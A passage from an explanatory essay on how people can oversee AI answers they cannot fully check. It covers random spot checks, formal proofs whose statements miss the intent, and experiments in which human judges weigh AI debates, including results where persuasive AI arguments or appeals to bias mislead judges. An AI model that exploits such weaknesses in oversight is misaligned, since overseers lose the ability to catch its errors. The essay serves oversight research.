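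A critic that finds nothing wrong can be dangerous because readers may take its silence as approval. Irons and colleagues' participants thought a second AI had checked each answer, and they accepted most of the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues mention similar results from fact-checking in 2024, where AI explanations led people to accept convincing wrong answers. An interface could reduce this risk by showing objections without any overall approval, though the experiments described here didn't test that.

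### Checks that don't depend on noticing

Zhang and colleagues also ask when a few small checks justify accepting a claim that is too hard to check as a whole. They require each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI responds. Choosing checks at random can provide this. If a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the problem.

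The editor could likewise send the pharmacist five of the page's 20 instructions, chosen at random, which would include the ibuprofen line a quarter of the time. With the invented figures for the reading protocol, 25 minutes of careful work gave the editor only a 15% chance of a sound objection. Random selection does better because the editor doesn't have to notice anything, and sending all 20 instructions would do better still.

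Some problems allow much stronger checks. Suppose an AI system multiplies two large grids of numbers, A and B, and gives the result as C. Checking every entry would take as long as doing the multiplication. Instead, a person can pick a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and test whether

A(B*r*) = C*r*

which takes far less arithmetic. If C is wrong, at least half of the possible columns expose it, so a wrong result passes ten such checks with a chance of at most

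(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

People make mistakes while checking, however, and under Zhang and colleagues' rule, one failed check is enough to reject a result. Adding checks therefore raises the risk of rejecting a right result, though it lowers the risk of accepting a wrong one. Someone who does each check correctly 98% of the time would do all ten correctly only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), so they could reject a right result in as many as 18% of cases.

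A simple test could also catch the ibuprofen line. The charity could search the page for every drug name and look each one up in a database of warfarin interactions. The test wouldn't require anyone to understand the page or feel uneasy about it. It would raise some false alarms, because many drugs interact with warfarin to some degree, including acetaminophen when people take a lot of it regularly. It would also miss the same advice if the page said "an anti-inflammatory tablet" without naming a drug.

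Programmers use tests in much the same way. A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what they should be. It can expose a bug that nobody spotted in the code, but it doesn't show whether the program works on inputs that nobody tried. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could write their own tests but still accepted many wrong programs.

A machine-checked proof covers every case. The AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant confirms that each step follows from the definitions and from earlier steps. A person who trusts the proof assistant doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is. Fluent writing and false confidence don't affect the check.

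What the person does have to read is the statement that the proof establishes. Zhang and colleagues point out that a formal theorem may not match the original informal claim. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers and asks for a proof that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before:

output₁ ≤ output₂ ≤ output₃ ≤ …

A program that deletes every number and returns an empty list meets this condition. The program would be useless despite its correct proof, because the statement didn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

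The students who checked proofs about divisibility by 3 had a similar problem. Half of them at first accepted an argument that proved the converse of the intended theorem. A proof assistant would reject that argument if someone had entered the intended theorem, but would accept it if they had entered the converse by mistake. Checking the one-line statement of the theorem is much less work than checking a whole proof, but the checker still has to understand what the statement means and what the theorem is for.

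The charity would have to make the same kind of judgment about its drug search. A computer can check that no drug named on the page interacts with warfarin, but the charity wants a page that patients can safely follow. A page that told patients to stop taking warfarin for a week before seeing a dentist would pass the search, but following that advice could cause a stroke.

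## Opposing arguments and more than one judge

Automatic tests don't catch every kind of dangerous advice, so a person still has to judge the AI's answer. That person may judge it better after reading the case against it.

### From imagining the opposite to reading it

In Lord, Lepper and Preston's death penalty experiment, asking people to consider the opposite result reduced their bias. The psychologists thought that people often favor their first view because the alternative never comes to mind. If so, asking them to be fair does little, because they already think they are being fair. Materials that made the opposite possibility prominent also reduced the bias, even without instructions to consider it.

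The editor can imagine a page that tells patients *not* to take ibuprofen, but can't say why it would. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges between them. One might argue that ibuprofen is fine with food, and the other that it makes bleeding more likely in people on warfarin. The editor then has to compare two arguments instead of thinking of an objection. An AI-written critique also gives the editor an objection, but in a debate the other side can answer it.

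Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. It relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). Whether this holds depends on the judge as well as the debaters. If one side says that ibuprofen doesn't act on vitamin K, the other can reply that the drug affects bleeding in other ways. The reply is correct and complete, but it helps only if the editor can see that it defeats the first argument.

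The editor also can't treat an objection alone as a warning. Researchers usually assign the sides, so one debater will attack the answer even when it is right.

### The first experiments with human judges

Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions from the QuALITY reading test and picked short extracts as evidence. Online workers then had 90 seconds with the passage to choose an answer. The extracts made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help further.

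Those arguments didn't respond to each other, so the team added rebuttals and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), judges who saw arguments and rebuttals answered 72.2% of questions correctly, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the passage and extracts. The difference was not reliable. (Recchia and colleagues later had a similar result with AI-written arguments for both sides.)

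Debate did better when the judge couldn't see the story at all. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Debaters had the full text and could reveal short quotations from it. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single advisor who has a 50% chance of being assigned the right answer to argue for. Judges were correct in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges correct in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

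A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate also helped when the debaters were AIs. People answered correctly 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Being able to question the debaters made no difference. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. If that holds for people, debate would become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing.

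### Why a hidden text is a poor stand-in for missing expertise

A judge who hasn't read a story lacks information that a quotation can supply. In both experiments, software marked quotations that matched the text word for word, so debaters couldn't invent evidence. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story. Once judges see the right sentence, they need only ordinary reading skills to understand it.

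An editor with no medical training may read the right sentence without understanding what it implies. The ibuprofen question is fairly easy because a quoted warning that names both drugs needs little interpretation. But in a dispute over when to restart warfarin after surgery, each side could quote a real study, and the editor would have to decide which study applied to the patients in question. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a limited kind of expertise gap and that larger gaps in knowledge or reasoning might give different results.

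Judges choosing between answers about a science fiction story also start without an opinion. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' sessions, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct. The editor, by contrast, starts out believing that ibuprofen is safe.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments that come closer to the editor's position in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on ten developments in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had an advantage because they knew more about the subject, not because a text was hidden from the judges.

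Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have built supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. Roughly half held the wrong view. Participants then chose between two narrower claims, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded some research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. After reading three rounds of debate, about 600 words at most, they chose again. The researchers told them not to look anything up. The table compares the main debate experiment with consultancy, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

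| Measure | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| correct before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| correct after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

People who talked to a consultant were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, and they ended up much more confident. People who read a debate were over three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. This is the best sign in the data that debate helped people recognize the truth, because if it had merely confused them, they would have abandoned right and wrong answers at similar rates.

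Accuracy after the debate was still low. Chance is 50%, and the debate group began below that. By a rough calculation, the debate group finished 9 percentage points ahead of the consultancy group, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24, so the evidence that people improved after a debate is stronger than the evidence that they outperformed the consultancy group. People who began with the wrong general view rose from 20% to 44%, still below chance. In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic; 58% of their answers were right, which was not reliably better than chance.

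For the editor, a verdict this weak would hardly change anything. Suppose that 5% of the instructions on a page are wrong, and that after a debate the editor judges 57.6% of them correctly, whether the instruction is right or wrong. When the editor rejects an instruction, the chance that it really is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.576) / (0.05 × 0.576 + 0.95 × 0.424) ≈ 0.07

or 7%, up from 5%. With the 88% accuracy that Khan and colleagues reported, it would be 28%, which is well worth a call to the pharmacist.

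The design could make debate look better or worse than it would be in practice. Carro and colleagues wrote the claims themselves and had no specialist check them. Each false claim had to fit a sweeping false belief, such as that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft, which a debater can refute by mentioning Concorde. A wrong dose in otherwise sound advice may be harder to expose. On the other hand, real overseers can look things up and take more time.

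### Judges who already hold strong views

Many more people have firm opinions about COVID-19 than about mirror-image molecules. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 skeptics. The participants judged specific claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, in which GPT-4o argued from supplied sources.

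| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| mainstream | 64.2% and 71.1% | 63.4% and 55.9% |
| skeptical | 62.0% and 69.0% | 59.3% and 64.3% |
| all | 63.2% and 70.1% | 61.4% and 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Among skeptics, its advantage over consultancy was not reliable.

This seems more encouraging than Carro and colleagues' finding that people with the wrong general view stayed below 50%. But the skeptics here started out nearly as accurate as everyone else, so their general views can't have determined many of their answers. Someone who believes that masks work, for example, could still misjudge a claim comparing cloth masks with surgical ones. Carro and colleagues chose claims that followed more directly from the general belief, so their study is the harder test of whether debate can overcome a mistaken belief.

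A judge's confidence in the specific answer may matter more than their general outlook. Debate corrected Rahman and colleagues' judges 61.5% of the time when they were wrong but less than 40% confident, compared with 33.3% when they were wrong and at least 70% confident. The editor, who has taken ibuprofen for years, would probably be in the more confident group.

Debate also improved calibration. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their stated probabilities after consultancy were less accurate than a constant 50%.

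Each session took about 11 minutes. At that rate, debating all 20 instructions on the warfarin page would take the editor more than three and a half hours, so someone would first have to choose which ones to debate.

### Adding up votes

If one judge is barely better than chance, several might do better together. After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When confident votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This was the study's best result for human judges, but it was only two groups out of 72 better than majority voting after the debate.

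Confidence was a reasonable guide to whether a judgment was correct. In a pool of individual judgments made after debates, 61.3% were correct. Just over a quarter of the judgments had a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, and 75% of those were correct.

Voting strengthens whatever tendency the individual judges have. If each of three judges is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

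p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is 0.65 when *p* is 0.60, but only 0.41 when *p* is 0.44. The results fit this pattern. Groups in which most members began with the right general view reached 83% by majority vote after the debate, while the other groups reached 42%.

Adding judges can't remove a mistake that most of them share, and would only make the wrong verdict more certain. Three editors who all think ibuprofen is harmless are little better than one. Debaters could also exploit shared biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Verdicts shifted by about 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose presentation played on judges' biases, whether or not that side was right.

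Discussion didn't improve accuracy either. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, people read a debate and then discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A charity with several editors should therefore record each editor's verdict before they talk.

It should also think twice before letting the majority decide. Suppose that each of five editors has a 0.03 chance of raising a sound objection to the ibuprofen line, as in the earlier figures, and that their chances are independent. The chance that at least one objects is

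1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

but the chance that three or more do is only about 0.0003. When most people are likely to miss an error, a majority vote throws away the rare catch. Sending every objection to the pharmacist would keep it, at the price of more false alarms. If each editor wrongly objected to one sound instruction in 50, the five together would query about one in ten.

### Panels whose members make different mistakes

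The usual response to shared biases is to choose judges who differ. Carro and colleagues tested this only with AI judges. They compared panels of seven copies of one model with panels drawn from several models, in which each judge had a different persona. The judges all read a debate and then discussed it.

| Panel of seven AI judges | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
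|---|---|---|---|---|
| same model | 50.9% | 48.1% | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| mixed models and personas | 58.3% | 64.3% | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon the correct answer than to adopt it in panels of identical models, but more likely to adopt it in mixed panels. The experiment can't show whether the models or the personas made the difference. It is also weak evidence about people, since debate improved the accuracy of some judge models and lowered that of others.

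Among human overseers, the differences that matter are in what people know about the question. Three editors of different ages and political views could all be unaware that ibuprofen affects bleeding. Replacing one of them with a pharmacist would help, but less than it should if the panel votes. Suppose that the pharmacist is right 95% of the time and each of the two editors 44% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when the pharmacist and at least one editor are right, or when both editors are right and the pharmacist is wrong:

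0.95 × (1 − 0.56²) + 0.05 × 0.44² ≈ 0.66

The charity would do far better to follow the pharmacist alone, who is right 95% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence would solve this only if the editors were much less sure than the pharmacist, but people who keep ibuprofen at home may feel quite sure it is safe.
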